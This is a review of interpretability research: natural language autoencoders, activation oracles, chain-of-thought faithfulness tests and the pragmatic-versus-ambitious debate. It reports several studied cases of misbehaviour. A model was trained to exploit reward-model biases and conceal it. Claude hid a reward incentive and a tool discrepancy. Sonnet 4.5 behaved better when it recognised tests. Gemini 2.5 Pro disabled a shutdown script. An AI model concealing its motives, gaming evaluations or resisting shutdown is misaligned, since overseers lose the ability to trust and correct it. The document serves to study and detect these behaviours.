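Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles. They found that it helps to begin with a more general exercise, in which the model has to reproduce, from an activation, up to 50 of the tokens that came before it. Most verbalisers explain only the model they were built from, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) extends the approach to activations from different models. In its tests, the verbaliser receives a question and the activations but not the original text, so it can't read the answer there.

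An activation oracle can still guess from the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several activation oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA data. Simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. In one case, a user had asked how to bypass electronic locks. When the researchers asked the oracle why the assistant had answered as it did, it confidently made up a story about making brand names memorable.

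An oracle's errors are hard to recognise because the question suggests a reasonable answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle that can't read the activation could still sensibly guess "yes". An unprompted description that mentions Russian is better evidence.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic designed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to produce unprompted descriptions. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five snippets of text about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, estimates the original activation from this text alone.

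If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those with the smallest error. No human has to know what the activation contains. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

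$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled words while the FVE rose. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and describes what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of it, and the verbaliser learns to produce such descriptions from the activation. This stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then limits how far the verbaliser's style can drift. The descriptions therefore read like a model's thoughts partly because another model wrote the first examples that way.

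Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. The scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

The descriptions also make false claims about the input text, at a rate the researchers call substantial and that stayed roughly flat during training. General claims were more often true than specific ones, although Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expected more abstract explanations to be less faithful. For instance, an explanation might correctly identify a text about a Korean dynasty but name a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable, so the researchers read the explanations for themes and don't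 rely on single details.

This advice is sensible, but it is based on claims that people can check against the text. They can't check claims about what the model believes or intends in this way, and nobody knows whether those claims are also more often true when they recur.

### How a false explanation can reconstruct well

Suppose an activation has only three entries, (9, 3, 1). The first records that the text is about Korean history and the second that it is a formal chronicle. The third is 1 if the text concerns King Sejong and −1 if it concerns King Jungjong. The verbaliser gets the subject and style right but names Jungjong, so the reconstructor returns (9, 3, −1). If the average activation is (0, 0, 0), the share of this activation that the reconstruction explains is

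$$1 - \frac{(1-(-1))^2}{9^2 + 3^2 + 1^2} = 1 - \frac{4}{91} \approx 0.96 .$$

A description that named no king might lead to (9, 3, 0) and a score of 0.99, so training discourages the false name, but only slightly. If the verbaliser often gets names wrong, the reconstructor will learn to ignore them and return (9, 3, 0) whichever king the text mentions. The true and false explanations will then score the same.

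Evidence from real NLAs is consistent with this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. But the difference was too noisy to use for deciding which claims in a particular explanation to believe.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims in the explanation. He took a published NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative. The original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but replacing a claim made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because, in a control, the test detected only 28% of topics that the activations were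 known to contain. Dividing 2% by 28% still gives only about 7%, and this is a rough correction at best because the control differs from the main test.

He also found that specific facts were mostly absent from the activation, which suggests one way inventions arise. The supervised stage trains the verbaliser to write detailed descriptions with names and quotations, so it may invent these details when the activation doesn't contain them.

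In a separate experiment on artificial stories, where he knew every fact, Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed private codes. False wording carried information to that reconstructor, but it lost most of its effect when he used an independently trained one. The explainer that selected "but" for negative film reviews used the same kind of code.

Larger NLAs don't seem to have this second problem so far. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. These changes would probably have destroyed a private code, but they would leave ordinary false details in place. For example, an explanation that wrongly mentions "King Jungjong" would still refer to the wrong king after paraphrasing.

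In the draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) separates two tasks that a good description might support, identifying which activation it describes and telling a true account of that activation from a similar false one. Denamganaï used a published autoencoder's own reconstructor as the judge. True accounts beat accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but they beat fluent accounts that differed in a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

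With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, 60.2% is not clearly better than guessing. The score may also be too low, because Denamganaï treats the NLA's own explanation as correct, although such explanations contain false claims. If an edit replaced a detail that was already wrong, the judge had no reason to prefer either version. The gap between this result and 320 out of 320 is still large, and it follows from the training objective, which does not require a description to rule out a close alternative.

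Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the philosophical version of this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They contrast the careful NLA paper with Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), whose subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator who had read only the announcement might treat an NLA's output as Claude's own report of its thoughts.

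Their argument is right about the reconstruction score, but it applies less well to the overall case for NLAs, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn about the same gap and rely on other evidence.

### Tests with planted facts

Part of that evidence comes from a model whose hidden behavior was already known. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of these was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

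Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an automated auditor to find the root cause. Auditors with an NLA could find it without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's output described this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, although one had a feature for chocolate in recipes.

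This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal something the model hides. But the descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned specific biases and not the idea of reward-model bias, so an auditor who used only that layer would have missed the root cause.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that nobody had planted in the model. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by language learners, and asked for the blogger's age, the book's period or the learner's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of these questions, the model answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself.

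They interpret this as latent knowledge, which the model has but can't report. Another explanation is that the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, worked out part of the answer from weaker clues in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could in principle make such inferences. Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who wants to know what the original model had worked out, but not to an auditor who only wants the answer.

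Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. The NLA's descriptions of these passages sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases appeared only about 1% of the time on transcripts without invented results. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

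Early in training, every test score improved. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. A rising FVE is therefore an unreliable sign that an NLA is becoming more useful.

The NLA made fewer false claims when another language model checked each description against the text during training and rewarded accurate ones. When this reward was used throughout training, the NLA learned to write vague descriptions, such as "academic event or presentation announcement", because vague claims are seldom false. Using the reward only in a short final phase largely avoided this. But the checker can judge only claims about the text and what follows it, so claims about the model's inner state are neither rewarded nor penalized.

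### Editing an explanation and watching the model

Researchers can also use an NLA to intervene on the model. They edit the description, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two results to the model's activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the rhyming couplet that Claude completes with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese". With a strong enough edit, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

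This is weaker evidence for the original description than it seems. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the reconstructor may simply have produced a vector that makes "mouse" more likely. Such a vector could have the same effect even if Claude had not been planning to write "rabbit". The researchers therefore designed a second experiment in which the edit didn't name the expected output.

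In that experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, but the background instructions (the system prompt) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's description did. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the resulting difference vector to a single token, Claude gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector of the same kind.

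So the activation at that token affects the choice of number, through something related to reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that this doesn't show that Claude has a *belief* about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could respond to the same edit. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

The same question arises about Claude's suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each of many transcripts and checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. They found such mentions in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, and both sessions were about designing evaluations. The mentions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 safety and capability tests. In seven of those 10 tests, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

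The descriptions mentioned suspicion of being tested less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and the rate changed as expected when they strengthened or weakened a direction for being tested. Both results give us reason to think the descriptions track something real. Šekrst and Geld object that this might be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. A description that mentions no suspicion is also weak evidence that the model has none. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, suspicion appeared in fewer transcripts' NLA descriptions than in Claude's own written reasoning, apparently because the relevant passage fell outside the 50 tokens examined.

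### The model's own account

Asking the model for its reasons takes far less work. Feldhus and Kopf note that explanations written by language models are more plausible than those from other methods but, like the hiring model's printed reason, may be unfaithful.

The standard test of faithfulness for chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer, is to add a hint to the question. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a suggestion that a certain option is right. If the answer changes, the hint mattered, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 30 of them. In the other 70, the reader sees an argument for the chosen option but no sign that the hint affected the choice.

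In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found such omissions in models that were prompted to write out their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. They reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that this training had not removed the problem.

These tests have a clear right answer, which is rare in this field, but they have limits. When a model doesn't mention a hint, the rest of its explanation isn't necessarily false, since it may have worked through the steps it wrote and used the hint to settle a doubt. A model could also learn to acknowledge every hint, including those it ignored, so a mention doesn't prove that the hint affected the answer. Finally, planted hints are simple, known causes, so results from them may not apply more broadly. *Would this change your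 answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

Larger models may explain their answers more faithfully. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, compared 75 models from 13 families and summarised the effect of size as "larger is better". They used counterfactual tests, which change the input and check whether the explanation reflects the changes that affected the answer. Further training to follow instructions brought trade-offs and no clear overall gain. These models are now old, and faithfulness on commonsense questions may not carry over to an agent that works for days.

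A model's reasoning may not have to be completely faithful to be useful for safety. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Reasoning that omits a hint about a history question may still reveal a plan to break into another company's servers. METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face largely because the agents had written so much about their reasons.

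This source of evidence can get worse as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model. Lower monitorability makes a transcript with nothing suspicious in it less reassuring, which matters for any oversight that relies mainly on reading transcripts. It also strengthens the case for checking activations, provided that investigators don't replace an unverified transcript with an unverified explanation of the activations.

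Comparing the two texts can be informative. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 and relied on that. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model drew more on its earlier answer than on the tool's, but didn't settle whether it had planned to deceive.

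### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Doshi-Velez and Kim's test measures whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output, and it can be used even when nobody knows the output's true cause. Karvonen and colleagues built a program called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to run tests of this kind on behaviour that nobody deliberately built into the model. CHIVE collects 30 answers to each of many real prompts, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause. One prompt contained a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, for the model Gemma-3-27B to explain. In 26 of 30 answers, the model wrongly gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The original mistake evidently came from the input names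 rather than the arithmetic.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, the model could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same with models from OpenAI and Google, and after the researchers had another model optimise the use of each tool overnight.

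The tools sometimes improved the predictions, but misleading outputs cancelled out the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A description of one activation can report that Gemma is processing the word "max" and predicting the number 9. But whether the first led to the second depends on what Gemma would have predicted if the prompt had been different, and a single activation may not contain that information.

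Bazzani and Mossing reached a similar result with a different method. They tested whether an NLA's description could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, not just that the hint was present. Their improvements to the NLA helped on most other tests but not on this one.

These findings are compatible with the successful audits. The auditors were looking for tendencies that training had hidden in the model and no transcript stated. Developers had trained those tendencies in deliberately, which may make them unusually prominent in the activations. In CHIVE, the cause was somewhere in the prompt, where a strong predictor could often spot it unaided. An NLA looks more useful for detecting that a model represents something unexpected than for explaining why it acted as it did.

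Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. Each model saw its own transcript and a proposed edit, answered yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour, and was trained on the measured result. The models became considerably better at this, even on planted hints, which the training had not included. Training models to write explanations instead gave mixed results. Even the successful models may not be introspecting, since they could have learned general rules about which edits affect models like them. But their answers can be tested, which is often not true of a fluent paragraph about motives.

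Testing them is also fairly cheap. A complete CHIVE investigation costs roughly one or two dollars, because the program only has to run the model on edited prompts. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. But these tests require permission to run the model, which METR lacked for the main model in its investigation.

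## Is research moving away from detailed mechanisms, and should it?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had spent the previous year moving away from its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now chooses problems that affect the safety of future AI systems and uses whatever method works, even one that doesn't look inside the model. The team was disappointed by how little detailed analysis, including its own, had achieved. It also found that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that matters today, which involves large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments.

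### How much has changed?

The statement is direct evidence of a shift at only one laboratory. OpenAI published its weight-sparse transformers in the same year, and in 2026 researchers interpreted such models weight by weight. Anthropic worked at several levels of abstraction within two years. It developed attribution graphs in 2025, and in 2026 it published the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words and sentences.

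The longer history doesn't run in one direction either. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers inspected single neurons by hand in the mid-2010s, then spent 2016 to 2019 training probes to find grammatical categories and other properties in whole activations. The circuits programme, which began around 2020, was therefore a move towards more detail. Research seems to have become steadily more abstract if we start from 2022, when researchers published the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, but a history starting in 2018 would include the earlier move towards detail.

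The answer also depends on what "abstract" means. The unit of analysis has grown even within mechanistic research. Barez and colleagues report an increasing move from neurons to features because single neurons often respond to unrelated concepts. This problem doesn't require a huge or widely deployed model, since it already existed in GPT-2 XL. The form of explanations has changed too, as researchers have built many tools since 2023 that explain models in ordinary language. The span of behavior that explanations cover has changed least, and most methods for finding circuits still explain a single token even though companies now run agents for days.

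Part of the change at Google DeepMind is that the team is willing to correct a model's behaviour with a very incomplete understanding of what causes it. A correction made without an explanation can be useful, but this part of the change is not a move towards more abstract explanations.

Statements of strategy can't show what most researchers do, so a claim about the whole field that rests only on them is an impression. Counting papers by method over several years, or comparing the methods that companies use to test each new model, would give much better evidence.

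### The complex-systems argument

In their commentary for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers *should* move to a higher level. They compare AI models to the weather and the human mind. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Their argument has roughly this form:

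1. A large model is a complex system, with a huge number of parts and countless weak, non-linear connections between them.
2. Complex systems have emergent properties, which appear only at a certain level of complexity and which the parts don't have individually.
3. The behaviour that people most want to explain, such as dishonesty, is an emergent property.
4. Scientists can often understand emergent properties by studying the system at a higher level, while details of the parts can be unnecessary or even misleading.
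5. Researchers should therefore start with high-level representations and not with neurons or circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott don't state the third premise, but the argument depends on it. The premise is plausible for dishonesty but much less plausible for closing a quotation mark, which a weight-sparse model does with 12 nodes.

The fourth premise matters most. It could mean that the parts alone are insufficient to explain the whole, so researchers also need to know how they are organised, or that the parts are uninformative, so studying them is a waste of time. Emergence supports the first reading, but the conclusion depends on something closer to the second.

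The ideal gas law, an example from *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), shows the difference. The law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without mentioning molecules. When steam at normal pressure cools from just above 100 °C to a degree lower, it condenses, and its volume falls by a factor of about 1,600. The law predicts a fall of only about 0.3%, and nothing in it indicates that the prediction will fail here. Olah, a researcher at Anthropic who helped start the circuits programme, thinks a theory of the parts should predict such exceptions. People can also find boiling points by experiment, but then they know them only for the liquids and pressures that somebody has tried.

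Similarly, a language model's loss curve can have a visible bump during training. Olah attributes it to the formation of induction heads, small circuits that continue repeated patterns. Studying a few parts of the model therefore helped explain an irregularity in the model's overall behaviour.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that short mechanistic explanations miss exceptions. But a single direction for honesty also compresses a great deal of behaviour, so it too can fail on unusual cases.

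They also note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that how the parts are organised matters more than any part on its own. This is a good objection to explaining a model one neuron at a time, but a circuit does describe how parts are organised. Researchers studying circuits found the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads fail.

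The comparisons with other sciences are less helpful than they look. Weather forecasters ignore molecules, but they still use physical laws to calculate how small parcels of air will move. Psychologists have less choice about where to start than interpretability researchers, because they can't record every neuron in a person's brain and rerun a thought with one of them changed.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes this second point more strongly. He replies to sceptics that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. This is a fair reply to the claim that understanding is impossible, but it applies less well to a system of agents that use outside tools and send each other messages, since such a system is neither closed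 nor, in ordinary use, deterministic.

### Does the record justify giving up?

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's results, calling the returns from more than a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, from 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences. But their list of failures also includes saliency maps, which don't identify a mechanism, so the record of mechanistic research is shorter than they suggest.

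Potts replies with cases in which analysis led to better models. In 2013, a method for examining image classifiers helped its inventors build one of the best classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads later informed the design of state space models, an alternative to transformers. But he concedes that interpretability has not come close to its goal of making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour. Developers corrected it by changing its training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing circuits.

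If Potts had to stake his livelihood on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as more depends on them.

That happened with at least one set of tests soon after he wrote. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When a team at Anthropic subtracted a direction representing being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind presents this work as a template for its own approach. It is also the kind of safety success Potts found lacking, though it supports looking inside models more than tracing circuits.

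### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's team recommends starting with a "North Star", a goal that would help make future AI systems safe. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when people test them. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe or adding a direction, and use more complicated methods only if these fail.

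Simple methods worked well for Sonnet 4.5. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

The 8% figure still needs to be read with care, because subtracting a direction might make a model behave worse by disrupting something other than its awareness of tests. The team calls this a core difficulty with such experiments. One check would be to subtract the same direction in situations the model doesn't take for tests. If its behaviour also got worse there, the direction would have to affect something else.

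The team also used this approach to study why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they specified in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. A circuit for "self-preservation" would therefore have been the wrong explanation in this case.

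The pragmatic approach grew partly out of the team's experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024. The researchers reduced the autoencoders' reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower error was good for. They learned more from testing predictions. For example, they expected a classifier built from readable features to work better on new kinds of input, but this was mostly false.

In its statement, the Google DeepMind team argues that an additional researcher is more likely to help by working on proxy tasks, and that ambitious reverse-engineering should also have to show results on tasks. This claim is narrower than the word "pivot" might suggest, because the team doesn't call ambitious work useless or ask people to stop doing it.

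### What a proxy task can miss

A proxy task can be a poor substitute for the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. The team recommends asking repeatedly how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

A deeper worry among critics of the programme is that scoring methods by their performance will crowd out understanding. Studying activations takes more work than rewriting a prompt, but the proxy task compares only the results. Suppose a circuit analysis takes three months and reduces deceptive answers from 10% to 6%, while a new prompt takes an afternoon and reduces them to 5%. The prompt scores better, so researchers may drop the analysis, even if it found a mechanism that also operates in other models. Over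 time, only research that beats the simple methods will survive, and that may not be the research that taught people the most.

Google DeepMind's partial answer is to test understanding directly with proxy tasks. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. Another possible task is to predict the effect of a particular change to the prompt. Scoring the circuit analysis on tasks like these would show whether it explained anything.

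This answer works for discoveries that lead to predictions researchers can test now. It is less satisfactory for basic science, which may take years to become useful. The team recommends limiting open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms the results. Such a limit would spare researchers many dead ends, but it would probably also prevent some discoveries that nobody could have justified in advance.

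### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of understanding detailed mechanisms in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He says he is speaking for himself, not necessarily for his team. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives a little information at a time and can mislead. He compares the older goal to using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

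Gao also argues that powerful future AI systems may look very different from today's models, and that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares using such a method without understanding it to repairing software by changing settings until the fault disappears.

Ambitious research also has measures of progress. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written explanation and check whether the model still performs well. They can also test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Ambitious research therefore measures how completely researchers understand a model, while the other programme measures what they can do with it.

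Gao cites as evidence of progress a comparison between the circuit that picks a name in GPT-2 small and newer circuits. The older circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. A circuit in a weight-sparse model can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained the newer models to be easy to interpret. He hopes to work up to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

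A reader's reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questions whether the goal is coherent. Models contain much of the detail of the world they learned about, more than any person can hold in mind. A person may only need to answer one question at a time, but to be certain of an answer, she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it, which again requires knowing the whole model. If she settles for a well-supported answer instead, her goal is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

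This seems right about *complete* understanding, but an unattainable goal can still guide useful work. Even tiny networks have proved hard to explain completely, which is a better reason to worry. Barez and colleagues describe networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a structure that generalises operations such as addition. Researchers published an explanation of these networks in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third team found in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete.

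Another reader of Gao's essay makes a stronger case for the ambitious programme. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds deception, they may teach it to hide deception from the detector, which becomes less useful the more they rely on it. Someone who understands how the deception arises might be able to remove its cause. However, Barez and colleagues think models could also learn to resist mechanistic analysis, for example by spreading a computation over more components.

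### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues describe six orientations, including the pragmatic and ambitious programmes. The table gives each one's goal, a main risk drawn from their discussion, and their ratings of how well it scales to larger models and how well it holds up if a model tries to deceive researchers.

| Orientation | Goal | Main risk | Scales | Robust to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
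| Pragmatic | Improve safety without waiting for full understanding | The mechanism stays unexplained, and a correction may fail on new inputs | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Find the complete causal account of a model | The work may be too expensive or impossible for the largest models | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities and mechanisms form during training | Researchers seldom have the saved stages of training they need | Low | Unknown |
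| Across time | Predict and shape behaviour during training | It needs the same access to training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Self-reports can be convincing but false | High | Low |
| Automated | Analyse models at scale with programs | One systematic error can affect every explanation | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and no orientation rates high in both columns. The third and fourth are easy to confuse, but developmental research mainly tries to explain learning, while interpretability across time tries to control its results. As an example of such control, researchers filtered information about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning this material after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it.

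Barez and colleagues think people need mechanistic analysis to show that a model lacks a capability, find intentions that its outputs don't reveal, understand how it produces a behaviour, and guarantee safety on untested inputs. They consider this analysis indispensable for safety in the near term, but leave open whether better training could eventually make it unnecessary.

Detailed mechanistic analysis is most needed for showing that something is absent from a model, but this is also what it is currently least able to do. A researcher has to examine nearly all of the model's computation to show an absence, and current analyses are far from complete. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. Because the circuit could be in the other 70%, they recommend that such a team report only that it found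 no deception circuit in the parts it examined.

### Rivals for money, checks on each other

The approaches compete for money and researchers' time. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues warn that heavy spending on mechanistic research could delay simpler safeguards. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to spend less on mechanistic research. They favour representation engineering, but the successes they list come from their own group.

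The approaches depend on each other for evidence more than this rivalry suggests. Olah explains why with an image classifier that has a detector for dogs' heads and, in the layer just before it, separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on the earlier layer will find a "dog head" direction, because those parts together predict a dog's head very well. A researcher who started out looking for a dog-head detector would wrongly conclude that this layer contains one, when it contains only detectors for its parts.

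Olah therefore starts with small parts, but he expects much of the exciting research to be about larger structures built on them. He compares circuits to the axioms of mathematics, which mathematicians can use to check a claim but rarely mention in their daily work. One possible larger structure is a family of features that follow a common pattern. If a model had a feature for each of 50,000 tokens in each of 100 languages, nobody could read all 5 million, but "token X in language Y" would describe them with two variables. Olah and the supporters of top-down research thus disagree more about where to start than about the goal.

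Detailed evidence can support less detailed evidence, and the reverse. In the rigged tool example, an attribution graph, the more detailed method, supported what a natural language autoencoder had suggested about Claude's sum. Conversely, the model's mistakes on long lists supported the bracket-counting circuit. Either case would have been weaker with only one kind of evidence.

Two methods can usefully check each other only if they can fail independently. A language model that labels features, writes explanations and grades both may repeat the same mistake at every step. Olah worries that using AI to audit AI might fail for the same reasons as the other safeguards. He would prefer interpretability that people can do themselves, but he accepts that automation may be the only way to keep up with larger models.
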